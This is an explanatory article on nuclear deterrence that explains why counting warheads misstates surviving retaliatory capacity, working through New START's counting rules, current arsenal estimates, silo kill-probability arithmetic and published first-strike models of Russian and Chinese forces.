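# Measuring surviving retaliatory capacity: what deterrence assessments miss when they count weapons

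## What is being measured, from the arsenal to the retaliation

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear-armed states, the threat that matters most is retaliation, in which the victim fires back and the attacker loses cities, armed forces or the ability to function as a country. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the victim's weapons before the victim could use them. Strategists call this opening nuclear attack a first strike. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's weapons, bases and command system rather than its cities.

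Deterrence therefore depends on what the victim would have left after a first strike. A state with 1,000 warheads at three airfields that its enemy has mapped may be able to retaliate with less than a state that has 50 warheads on submarines nobody can find. Analysts call the weapons that physically survive the residual force. Even that overstates the threat to the attacker, because a surviving missile must still be ordered to launch, work properly and get past any defences. Surviving retaliatory capacity is what remains after those further losses, and it is much harder to estimate than the size of an arsenal.

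### From warheads owned to an attacker's decision

The path from an arsenal on paper to a deterred attacker has seven steps:

1. **Weapons owned.** Every intact warhead, including those in storage and those waiting for dismantlement.
2. **Weapons ready.** The warheads on missiles or at operational bases and, among those, the ones that are dispersed, at sea or ready to launch at a given moment. That last share is the force's alert state.
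3. **Weapons that survive.** The residual force. Its size depends on whether the attacker knows where the weapons are, how well their shelters protect them, and how likely each attacking warhead is to destroy its target.
4. **Weapons that receive an order.** Someone with authority has to be alive, decide to retaliate and reach the crews. The people, sensors and communications that make this possible are known as nuclear command and control.
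5. **Weapons that arrive.** Some missiles fail in flight, and defences may stop others.
6. **Damage done.** The same number of arriving warheads can do very different harm depending on their explosive power and their targets.
7. **The attacker's judgement of all this beforehand.** Deterrence succeeds or fails here, while every weapon is still in its silo or submarine.

Losses compound at each step. If half the weapons made it through each of the four steps from readiness to arrival, one in sixteen of those owned would reach a target. If 60 percent made it through each step, the share reaching a target would double to about one in eight. An analyst who is a little too optimistic at every step can therefore badly overestimate the total.

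The order of the steps can also change. The list describes a state that absorbs an attack and then retaliates. Under launch on warning, a state fires after it detects an attack but before the attack lands, so the command to launch comes first and missiles launched in time do not have to survive the attack. The US Department of Defense believes China is working towards such a posture, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, the arsenals chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

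The seventh step differs from the others because it depends on what the attacker believes. An attacker cannot observe how many missiles would survive or whether an order would get through, so it has to estimate. A force that would survive gives a state little protection if the attacker wrongly believes that one well-planned strike would destroy everything, but even a weak force can deter an attacker that overestimates it.

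### Why public debate counts weapons

Most public argument about nuclear forces understandably stays at the first two steps. Satellites can photograph a silo field or a submarine in port, and anyone can compare two totals. Governments can write a ceiling into a treaty and send inspectors to check it, but inspectors cannot verify the probability that a launch order reaches a submarine.

Both sides in the dispute over whether China should join arms control talks base their arguments on warhead counts. American officials cite the growth of China's arsenal from 200 warheads to over 600 after 2020, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

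New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, is a good example of how such counting works. The two governments signed it in 2010. Its text, headed *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set three ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
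- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not

The third ceiling covered empty launchers so that neither side could expand its deployed force quickly, as the Federation of American Scientists explains in *The Aftermath*.

The counting rules were based on what the other side could see. Under the treaty, a silo counted once its door was in place and closed, a mobile launcher when it left the factory, and a submarine's launchers when the submarine first entered the water. The parties promised not to hide their forces from each other's satellites. Each missile counted for the number of warheads it actually carried, and inspectors visiting a base could check how many were on a given missile.

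Bombers were the exception, because each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, whatever its load. An American B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, but the weapons are normally stored on the base, so counting only those on the aircraft would have given a total near zero. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles and about 300 weapons at its bomber bases, and that it normally deploys about 50 nuclear bombers. That force counts as roughly 1,420 warheads under the treaty's rules but includes about 1,670 weapons.

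The ceilings also left out every warhead in storage and all shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has an estimated 1,794. For a study of retaliation, the most important omission is survivability. The treaty let each side choose the composition of its force, so a country with all 1,550 warheads in silos would have declared the same total as one with all 1,550 on submarines, even though a first strike would affect the two forces very differently.

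### The treaty's present status

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreement has replaced it. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, as the Los Angeles Times reports. Russia made its last declaration in September 2022, when it reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the treaty's limit, on 540 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

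Putin had offered to keep to the central limits for another year if Washington did the same. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump did not accept the offer and called for a new agreement instead. Russia has since said that it will stay within the limits in the near term, according to notes that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published with its estimate of Russian forces. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two governments were not discussing the subject.

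On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Counting has become less reliable now that the treaty is gone. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia's long-range missiles carry about 1,596 warheads, which is above the treaty limit of 1,550 even before adding any bombers. But this is weak evidence that Russia has broken its word. The same researchers raised their estimate of all deployed Russian warheads by 78 in a single year, mainly because they reassessed Russia's deployments, and that revision is larger than the apparent excess. Inspectors could have settled the matter by looking at the missiles.

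### Current arsenals

The table gives SIPRI's January 2026 estimates, from Kristensen and Korda. "Deployed" means a warhead is on a missile or at a base with operational forces. A stored warhead would need some preparation before use, such as installing components and loading it onto a launcher.

| | Deployed | Stored | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
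| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | none listed | 620 |

The table's totals measure the first step, weapons owned, and its deployed column roughly measures the second, weapons ready. The table does not measure the third step.

All of these numbers are estimates, since governments keep the exact ones secret. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads in its usable stockpile, which excludes retired weapons. SIPRI's figure is 4,400, and *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gave the same number in May. The difference of 200 warheads is almost as large as the whole British arsenal.

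Comparisons between countries depend heavily on whether one counts all warheads, deployed warheads or launchers. The United States has about eight times as many warheads as China, but about 52 times as many deployed warheads, because China is thought to keep most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. SIPRI estimates that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is the least certain in the table. It rests partly on private remarks by US officials that Chinese submarines may be carrying nuclear-armed missiles on patrol.

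Counting deployed warheads also overstates readiness. SIPRI lists 120 of Britain's roughly 225 warheads as deployed, but only about 40 are on the one submarine at sea at any given time. The rest of the 120 belong to two other submarines that could sail. Worldwide, Kristensen and Korda count 12,187 warheads, of which 4,012 are deployed and between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert on ballistic missiles. So even before an attack, more than four-fifths of the world's warheads are not on high alert.

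The number of weapons a country has ready to use can change faster than the number it owns. In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Knox (2026) estimates that the United States and Russia could each field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Part of that capacity is already in American silos, where 200 of the 400 missiles can carry up to three warheads but now carry one each. Loading more would raise the deployed count but do little for retaliation if an attacker destroyed the silos first, since a silo with three warheads is no harder to destroy than a silo with one and is a more valuable target.

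### Capability and credibility

Everything discussed so far concerns capability, or whether the state could retaliate. Credibility is a separate matter of whether it would, and in particular whether the attacker thinks it would. This depends on political resolve, meaning leaders' willingness to order retaliation and accept the consequences.

Governments sometimes try to make their deterrents more credible without changing their arsenals. In July 2025 Britain and France signed the Northwood Declaration, which affirms that any "extreme threat to Europe" would bring a response from both of them. The declaration added no warheads, but was meant to change what an attacker would expect the two governments to do with the ones they had.

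Statements can also conflict. After Pakistan signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia in September 2025, its defence minister suggested that Pakistan's nuclear capabilities "will be made available" to the Saudis. He also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar" of the pact. Kristensen and Korda estimate Pakistan's stockpile at 170 warheads both before and after the pact. An attacker considering a strike on Saudi Arabia would learn very little from that number.

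An assessment needs to cover both the surviving weapons and the will to use them. Leaders who are certain to retaliate cannot do so if their missiles have been destroyed, and a hundred surviving missiles may not deter an attacker who is convinced that nobody will fire them. A large enough surviving force may well make the question of will unimportant, because few leaders would risk their own cities on the hope that the victim would hold back. But that is a claim about how attackers think, so it needs evidence about attackers rather than a better count of missiles.

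### State B

Public sources give fair estimates of how many warheads the real nuclear powers own. They give much less on how often missiles move, how many would work or how quickly an order would travel. An invented country makes it possible to work through the whole calculation anyway. State B has 240 nuclear warheads, which makes its arsenal slightly larger than Britain's and well under half the size of China's. **All of its numbers are invented for illustration.**

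| Part of the force | Arrangement | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | 100 missiles with one warhead each | 100 |
| Mobile missiles | 60 missiles with one warhead each | 60 |
| Submarines | 5 submarines with 16 warheads each | 80 |
| **Total** | | **240** |

State B has no bombers and no reserve of stored warheads. If all its submarines have their missiles aboard, a count under New START's rules would give the correct total of 240 warheads.

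State B's silos, mobile missiles and submarines pose different problems for an attacker. The silos are numerous and well protected, but they never move, so an attacker can learn their positions years in advance. The mobile missiles can leave their bases and hide if State B sends them out in time. The submarines are very hard to find at sea but very easy to find in port. The five submarines carry a third of the country's warheads, and losing one would remove as many warheads as losing sixteen silos.

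## Calculating what survives at known locations

State B's silos are the easiest part of its force to assess because an attacker knows where they are. The outcome of an attack on them depends on how accurately the warheads land, how many work and how well the silos withstand a nearby explosion. Analysts have used much the same short calculation since the Cold War, and it also works for airfields, submarine ports and anything else that stays in one place. The calculation assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive, which would be false if State B launched on warning.

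### How close a warhead has to land

A nuclear explosion usually destroys a silo through its blast wave, so engineers rate silos by the pressure they can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) studied a hypothetical Soviet strike on American silos that could withstand about 2,000 psi. A half-megaton warhead produces that pressure out to roughly 300 metres, which is its **lethal radius** against such a silo. In the standard calculation, whether the silo survives depends only on whether the warhead explodes within that radius.

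The lethal radius shrinks as the target gets harder. It grows roughly with the cube root of the warhead's yield (its explosive power), so doubling the radius takes about eight times the yield.

The usual measure of accuracy is the **circular error probable** (CEP). If an attacker fired many warheads at one target, half of them would land within one CEP of the centre of the scatter. A smaller CEP means a more accurate missile.

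These two distances give the single-shot kill probability, which is the chance that one warhead, if it works, destroys the target it is aimed at:

**Single-shot kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)**

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the kill probability is 50 percent, because half the warheads land within that distance. Bunn and Tsipis used a CEP of 250 metres for the Soviet SS-19 missile. Dividing the lethal radius of 300 metres by this CEP gives 1.2, the square of which is 1.44, so the formula gives a kill probability of 63 percent.

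Because of the cube root and the square, accuracy matters much more than yield. Halving the SS-19's CEP to 125 metres would have raised its kill probability from 63 to 98 percent. To get the same improvement from yield alone, the Soviet Union would have needed warheads eight times as powerful.

The blast from the same warhead still reaches 40 psi at 1,400 metres, so an error of 250 metres hardly matters against a softer target that fails at that pressure. The attacker's main uncertainty is whether the warhead will work.

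Some warheads will not. The missile may fail to launch, a rocket stage may fail in flight or the warhead may not explode. If R is the reliability, meaning the share of warheads that arrive and explode as intended, then the chance that any one warhead destroys its target is:

**p = R × single-shot kill probability**

### From one warhead to a hundred silos

An attacker can improve its odds by sending several warheads to each silo, since a silo then survives only if all of them fail. If warheads succeed or fail independently, the chance that a silo survives n warheads is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying this by the number of silos gives the expected number of surviving silos. The chance that no silo survives is (1 − (1 − p)^n) raised to the power of the number of silos.

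Suppose that State B's enemy has warheads with a single-shot kill probability of 0.95 and a reliability of 0.9. Then p is 0.855, and a silo attacked by two warheads has a survival chance of 0.145 squared, or about 2.1 percent. State B has 100 silos, so on average 2.1 of them survive. These are the results for different sizes of attack:

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Average number of silos surviving | Chance that none survive |
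|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 14.5 | Close to zero |
| 2 | 200 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 4 | 400 | 0.04 | 96% |

The average number of survivors and the chance of zero survivors can leave very different impressions. With two warheads per silo, the attacker destroys about 98 percent of the silos on average, but there is an 88 percent chance that at least one missile is left. An attacker that wants to escape retaliation altogether cares about the second figure. Even if accuracy were perfect and every working warhead destroyed its target, the attacker would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100 silos with two warheads each, because one warhead in ten would not work.

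The table treats all the silos as identical, which helps make extra warheads look very effective. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* (Rodriguez, 2019) describes a 2001 model by McKinzie and colleagues of an American attack on Russia's 360 silos. In the model, a 335-kiloton warhead had a 66 percent chance of severely damaging a silo of a type built around 1966, but only 39 percent against one from around 1975. An attack with 720 warheads, or two per silo on average, left 24 silos without severe damage. Another 360 warheads reduced that number by only seven.

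If all the Russian silos had been equally hard, those additional warheads should have destroyed about 18 of the remaining 24. The most likely explanation is that the silos that survived two warheads were mostly the hardest ones. An analyst who applies an average kill probability to a force of mixed hardness will therefore tend to overestimate what the last few hundred warheads can destroy.

### When all the warheads share a fault

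Planners try to make the independence assumption true. For example, they can aim two warheads from different missiles at each silo, so that one missile's failure does not stop both warheads. But this does not protect against a common-cause failure, which is a fault shared by all the missiles, such as a design flaw in the fuse or an error in the guidance software.

Suppose the attacker believes p is 0.855 when it is really 0.6. Either a reliability of 63 percent instead of 90 or a CEP 65 percent larger than the attacker estimated would explain the difference. Each silo then has a 16 percent chance of surviving two warheads. About 16 of State B's missiles survive instead of two, and the chance that none survive is practically zero.

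Even a small chance of such a fault makes it much more likely that many silos survive. If all the warheads are independent and p is 0.855, the chance that ten or more silos survive is about 1 in 20,000. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a hidden fault has lowered p to 0.6, that figure rises to nearly 1 in 10. The expected number of survivors rises much less, from 2.1 to 3.5, so an estimate that reports only the average would mostly hide the danger.

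An attacker cannot easily rule this out by testing. Bunn and Tsipis wrote in 1983 that each flight test used up a missile that often cost more than $10 million, and that the United States typically based its main estimate of a new missile's reliability and accuracy on 25 to 30 flights. If 27 out of 30 flights succeed, the estimated reliability is 90 percent, but the standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 98 percent. If the true reliability were 73 percent, about nine of State B's silos would survive. If it were 98 percent, there would be only about a 40 percent chance that any did.

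### Systematic aiming error

After the Soviet Union began testing a more accurate guidance system in 1977, American strategists feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most American land-based missiles. The simple calculation appeared to support them. Two perfectly reliable SS-19 warheads would destroy a silo 86 percent of the time, or 72 percent with a more plausible reliability of 75 percent. Responding to this political argument, Bunn and Tsipis accepted the arithmetic but asked how sure a Soviet planner could be of its inputs.

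One of their main concerns was systematic aiming error, or bias. The CEP describes how widely warheads scatter around their average point of impact. The standard formula assumes that this point is the target, but bias can shift it. If the attacker has misjudged the position of one silo by 20 metres, it has probably made the same mistake for the neighbouring silos. Winds over a missile field push all the arriving warheads in the same direction. Guidance systems cannot measure gravity directly, so they rely on the attacker's map of the earth's gravity, and missiles launched from the same area share any error in that map.

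Bias is a common-cause failure, so using more warheads in the attack does not average it out. Bunn and Tsipis compared random errors to 2,000 rolls of a die, whose average is very predictable. An error that all the warheads share is more like a single roll, which is hard to predict.

Biases below about 100 metres made almost no difference, because the lethal radius was three times as large. But a bias of about 280 metres cut the share of silos destroyed from 72 to 50 percent. Peacetime tests could remove much of the bias in the guidance system, but not bias from the route or the weather, which would have been different in a war. American test warheads came down in a Pacific lagoon with some of the calmest air in the world. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000.

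Outsiders know even less than the attacker about missile accuracy. Missile test results are among the US government's most closely guarded secrets, so a New York Review of Books article on bias relied on interviews with scientists and former officials. All public calculations of silo survival have this weakness because they depend on an estimated CEP.

### Fratricide

The other problem that Bunn and Tsipis emphasised is fratricide, in which one nuclear explosion disables other warheads from the same attack. How it happens depends on the interval between explosions:

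- If two warheads arrive at the same silo together, radiation from the one that explodes first destroys the other.
- If the second arrives seconds later, it meets a fireball, violent winds and debris. A warhead enters the atmosphere at several kilometres per second, so a particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy it.
- If the second arrives ten minutes later, most of the violence is over, but the mushroom clouds from neighbouring silos have merged into one blanket of dust. The dust wears away the warhead's nose cone and makes it less accurate. Large particles can take up to 20 minutes to fall.

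Nobody has tested fratricide, so Bunn and Tsipis had to guess its effect. They assumed that after a ten-minute wait, the cloud from the earlier explosions would destroy 5 percent of the later warheads and double the aiming error the rest picked up during re-entry. Those assumptions alone reduced the calculated share of silos destroyed from 72 to 65 percent.

Waiting also gives the victim time to fire. A missile climbing out of its silo moves much more slowly than an arriving warhead, so it can pass through the dust safely. If the attacker's warheads are 75 percent reliable, at least a quarter of the silos would survive the first wave undamaged because the warheads aimed at them would fail. If the missiles in those silos launched during the pause, the share destroyed would fall to 56 percent. The attacker might prevent these launches by exploding more warheads above the field at regular intervals,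 a tactic known as pindown.

Bunn and Tsipis then examined what would happen if the attacker's other estimates were slightly wrong:

| What happens in the attack | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Everything goes as expected, with 75% reliability | 72% |
| Missiles are 10% less accurate | 66% |
| Missiles are 10% less reliable | 67% |
| Warheads have 25% less effective yield | 66% |
| Silos are 20% harder | 68% |
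| Mild fratricide | 65% |
| All five problems occur together | 45% |
| All five occur, with a bias of about 280 metres | 31% |

Each of these errors is plausible. One new American warhead yielded much less in its first three tests than its designers had predicted. No country had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so estimates of hardness came from theory and scale models.

Bunn and Tsipis said that all the errors were very unlikely to go against the attacker at once. They concluded that an attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 percent of the American silos, and that quoting one precise figure was "grotesquely misleading". Their range covers only technical uncertainty, not what American leaders would have done during the half hour the missiles were in flight.

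The attacker also had to consider how many warheads it would use for each one it destroyed. In the worst case without bias, a third warhead per silo would have raised the share destroyed from 45 to 57 percent, using 1,000 Soviet warheads to destroy about 250 American ones. The ratio would have been much better for the attacker against the MX, a planned American missile with ten warheads. Two hundred Soviet warheads, half of them unusually large, could have destroyed 77 of 100 MX missiles and the 770 warheads on them, even with fratricide and some bad luck. State B's silos hold one warhead each, so an attacker that sends two to each silo uses about twice as many warheads as it destroys.

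### A modelled strike on Russia

A force can also become vulnerable because its owner neglects it. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, argued that this was happening to Russia. MAD is mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. American weapons had steadily improved, while Russia's forces had decayed and China was modernising slowly. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", meaning it could conceivably destroy all of either country's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike.

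Lieber and Press tested the claim on Russia with a simple model of a surprise attack. In the model, the United States used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets, about 3.6 per target. Russia's forces were at normal peacetime readiness, with submarines in port, bombers concentrated at a few bases and mobile missiles in garrison. Lieber and Press assumed that Russia would not launch before the first warheads landed, partly because its early warning system was in poor condition. They found that such an attack would have a reasonable chance of success, but they wrote that an attack on an alerted Russian force would probably fail.

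A "reasonable chance" of destroying all 799 targets is a very demanding standard. If the targets' fates are independent, even a 50% chance of destroying them all requires each target's chance of surviving to be below about 1 in 1,150. With the kill probability from State B's example, three warheads per target would not be enough, but four would. A fault shared by the American missiles could easily invalidate this result.

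Lieber and Press also published a shorter version of the argument in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, which caused an uproar in Russia. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reported that commentators there considered its logic flawed, its methods questionable and its publication irresponsible. In the United States, the longer article prompted a more detailed exchange, *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), which contains three critical letters and a reply from Lieber and Press. Lantis and Sauer mainly disputed the political value of primacy. James Wirtz, a scholar at the US Naval Postgraduate School, criticised the model itself.

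Wirtz argued that the model's assumptions had determined its result. If Russia's submarines are in port, its mobile missiles are in their garrisons and nobody in Moscow reacts in time, the United States is bound to do well. Those conditions would be most likely in calm periods, when Washington would have no reason to attack. In a crisis, Washington might have a reason, but Russia could send a few submarines to sea and disperse some of its mobile missiles. Wirtz thought American leaders would need "nerves of steel or brains of lead" to act on such a calculation. He also noted that the modelled attack spared Russia's command posts, and that Russia would still have hundreds of shorter-range nuclear weapons to use against American allies.

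In their reply, Lieber and Press pointed out that they had rerun the model with different levels of reliability and accuracy, rather than assuming that American weapons would work perfectly. They also noted that the attack would not have used up the American arsenal, because more than 350 deployed warheads would have remained. They doubted that Russia, which had suffered a catastrophic surprise attack in 1941, would accept being vulnerable in peacetime. They expected dispersal to protect Russia less over time, because its submarines rarely went on patrol and their crews were losing their skills.

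Wirtz had disputed the assumptions behind Lieber and Press's finding that a disarming strike was possible, so their claim that none of the letters disputed the finding is too generous to their model. Both sides agreed that Russia's alert state mattered more than the accuracy of American missiles. The model is best read as a useful warning about how Russia was operating its forces in the early 2000s.

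The expected decline did not continue. By 2017 Russia was putting a larger share of its warheads on mobile missiles, building quieter submarines and working to restore its early warning system, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). In 2019 Rodriguez estimated, partly by guesswork, that between 450 and 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American first strike.

### What better accuracy has changed

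Bunn and Tsipis had warned that their reassuring conclusion might not last. Missile accuracy had been doubling about every seven years. They calculated that Soviet missiles twice as accurate would destroy more than 80 percent of American silos, even with some fratricide and bad luck, because a missile that is much more accurate than it needs to be can tolerate many small errors.

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that new technology was making nuclear forces harder to protect. They estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in the mid-1980s and has about a 90 percent chance today. Submarine crews can now determine their position much more precisely when they fire, and their missiles have better guidance. Lieber and Press concluded that plausible attacks could eliminate as many as 200 hardened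 silos. Greater accuracy has also made smaller warheads useful against silos, since halving the CEP gives the same kill probability with one-eighth of the yield.

The formula shows why the older uncertainties now matter less. A 10 percent loss of accuracy would have reduced the SS-19's single-shot kill probability from 63 to 56 percent. For the warheads in State B's example, the same loss lowers it from 95 to about 92 percent. Bias also matters less when accuracy is better, because warheads that cluster tightly around a point 100 metres from a silo will still nearly all land within a 300-metre lethal radius.

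Lieber and Press believe that accuracy has largely solved fratricide too. Near misses used to cause the most trouble because they left the silo intact but raised a cloud that protected it from the next warhead. Lieber and Press estimate that such misses have virtually disappeared, according to a review from ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security. Now a warhead either destroys the silo, making the next one unnecessary, or fails on the way, usually without raising a cloud.

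This is a good argument about explosions at the same silo, but it does not address dust from neighbouring silos. In Bunn and Tsipis's example, the silos are eight kilometres apart. One minute after the explosions, each cloud has a radius of 2.5 kilometres, so there are still gaps between them, but after ten minutes the clouds have merged. An attacker could probably avoid most of the dust by landing its second warheads within a minute or so of the first, but it would have to coordinate hundreds of missiles very precisely, which no country has ever tried.

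Better accuracy has done less to make missiles reliable, and it doesn't help an attacker learn how hard the other side's silos are. If State B's silos were twice as hard as its enemy believed, between five and six would survive instead of two. Even modern missiles miss or fail 20 to 30 percent of the time, according to a passage Rodriguez quotes from Lieber and Press's 2017 article, compared with 14.5 percent in State B's example. At 20 to 30 percent, two warheads per silo would leave State B with between four and nine of its hundred silo-based missiles.

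## Estimating what survives among mobile missiles, submarines and bombers

State B's 60 mobile missiles and five submarines are much softer targets than its silos. A missile truck has little protection against blast, so an attacker that knew its exact location would not need a very accurate warhead. These forces survive because the attacker may not know where they are when its weapons arrive.

The calculation therefore depends mainly on intelligence, which is harder to express as a number. A country can test a missile 30 times to estimate its reliability, but it can't run 30 trials of finding another country's submarines in a war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) attributes the difficulty of disarming strikes largely to the need to find launchers or submarines and then track them long enough for a weapon to reach them.

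### From finding a launcher to hitting it

The attacker has to succeed at three things in a row, so the probabilities multiply:

**Chance of destroying a dispersed weapon = chance of finding it × chance of keeping track of it × chance that the attacking weapon destroys it**

An attacker that succeeds 89 percent of the time at each step destroys about 70 percent of the dispersed weapons. If it succeeds 70 percent of the time at each step, it destroys only about a third.

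This formula applies only to weapons that have left their bases, since the attacker already knows where the garrisons and ports are. As pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Russia and China both keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. A strike without warning would catch most of them there, so an analyst first needs to know the alert state.

A mobile launcher's chance of surviving depends heavily on the delay between its last sighting and the explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and that a nuclear explosion within three kilometres would wreck it. If the last sighting is 30 minutes old, which is about how long a missile takes to fly between continents, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 20 kilometres. That circle is 44 times as large as the area one warhead would cover. With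 a delay of 15 minutes, it is 11 times as large as that area, and with a delay of five minutes, one warhead would cover most of it.

The search area grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay helps the attacker as much as quadrupling its warheads. Real launchers are somewhat easier to catch than this suggests because they are heavy vehicles that mostly have to stay on roads.

### Watching launchers from space

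Li and Wu (2024) describe in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* how the United States has tried to track Chinese mobile missiles. Ordinary imaging satellites can find fixed sites, but they cannot follow a launcher continuously because darkness or cloud may hide it. Radar works in both conditions, so the United States has worked since 1998 on satellites that carry a ground moving target indicator, a radar that detects moving vehicles.

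The radar relies on the Doppler effect. When a beam bounces off something moving towards or away from the satellite, its frequency changes. The system discards every echo with an unchanged frequency, which removes the landscape and leaves the moving vehicles.

Designs from around 2000 called for about 20 satellites at an altitude of roughly 1,000 kilometres. Each could have detected a large vehicle up to 2,800 kilometres away and followed it for more than ten minutes before the next satellite took over. Together they would have covered most of the earth, but not the poles.

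A launcher can escape such a system by stopping or by driving at right angles to the beam, because in either case it looks like part of the landscape. The attacker can also lose the target at each handover. If an hour of tracking took five handovers and each worked 95 percent of the time, the attacker would still be following the launcher at the end of the hour in only 77 percent of cases.

The radars also need very large antennas. As of 2024 the United States had not deployed such a system in orbit, although several military and intelligence organisations were working on one. Aircraft can carry similar radars but may have to enter defended airspace to use them.

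Lieber and Press, whose 2017 article argued that accuracy had undermined hardened silos, also argued that better sensors were undermining concealment. That trend is plausible, but defenders adapt too. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a Foreign Policy Research Institute study, treats the missiles and the hunt for them as evolving together. For example, a defender may respond to new satellites by building more tunnels and decoys. An estimated detection probability can therefore go out of date within a few years, whereas a silo's hardness changes only when someone rebuilds it.

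### Listening for submarines

Navies detect submarines mainly by their noise. During the Cold War, the United States laid a network of underwater microphones that could detect the early, noisy Soviet submarines across an ocean. As Soviet submarines became quieter, the network's range fell sharply. The United States responded by placing sensors on the seabed in narrow passages, where they can detect even very quiet submarines that pass overhead.

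The other method is trailing, in which an attack submarine waits near the enemy's port and follows a missile submarine when it leaves. Li and Wu explain that trailing works only if the target is noisier than the pursuer, because the pursuer has to stay close enough to hear the target without being heard. If both boats are quiet, that distance becomes so short that they may collide.

Geography makes this harder for China. Its submarines have to pass through a few channels between islands that the United States and its allies control. They could stay near the Chinese coast instead, but China's newest submarine missile, the JL-3, has a range of about 9,700 kilometres, which is barely enough to reach the north-western United States from the waters near Qingdao.

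China's submarines may not be safe near the coast either. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, found that the Type 094, China's current missile submarine, was noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. A 2009 US Navy chart showed it as louder than a Cold War Soviet missile submarine. China has since introduced an improved version and is developing a successor, so these findings probably understate what its next submarines will be able to do.

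### Wu's model of China's force

Glaser and Fetter (2016) examined whether the United States should preserve and improve its ability to limit the damage that China could do in a nuclear war. They considered this choice central to American nuclear strategy, but it had received little public attention. Simulating a first strike is one way to judge how much of that ability exists.

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese nuclear analyst Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate China's surviving retaliatory capacity. He modeled hypothetical strikes on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured.

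The model assumes that China would move its mobile missiles from their garrisons to underground sites in a crisis, which would give the attacker several chances to detect each launcher. For example, if a launcher had an 80 percent chance of escaping detection at each of four stages, only 41 percent of launchers would escape detection at all four.

In a talk about the same model, Wu (2019) attributed the result partly to Chinese leaders' decisions to put political control of the weapons ahead of their survivability and to rely on the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Warheads in central storage are easier for a government to control than warheads on trucks in the countryside, but also easier for an attacker to find. Wu concluded that China had set itself a very low standard for effective deterrence.

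### The CSIS estimate for 2025 and 2035

China has built hundreds of silos since the last of Wu's cases. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, applies his model to China's 2025 force and to a notional force for 2035. It concludes that this expansion has done little for China's ability to retaliate:

| Part of China's force | Result of an American first strike |
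|---|---|
| Silos, 2025 | None expected to survive |
| Silos, 2035 | At most two or three missiles expected to survive, even if China arms all its new silos |
| Mobile missiles in peacetime | Very few survive |
| Mobile missiles on high alert, 2030s | At most 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

The silo figures are averages. If the silos' fates are independent, an average of two or three survivors means the attacker has only about a 5 to 14 percent chance of destroying every silo.

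The results depend on several assumptions:

- **China does not launch before the warheads land.** CSIS notes that China has only three early-warning satellites in orbit.
- **American warheads are as accurate, and Chinese silos as hard, as earlier studies estimated.** Both figures carry the uncertainties of any silo calculation.
- **Detection probabilities follow Wu's 2020 study, and American surveillance keeps improving.**
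- **China assumes that a good many of its own warheads would fail.** This is one reason why the number of working warheads is so low.
- **China's mobile brigades all have their full number of launchers by 2035.** This assumption favours China.
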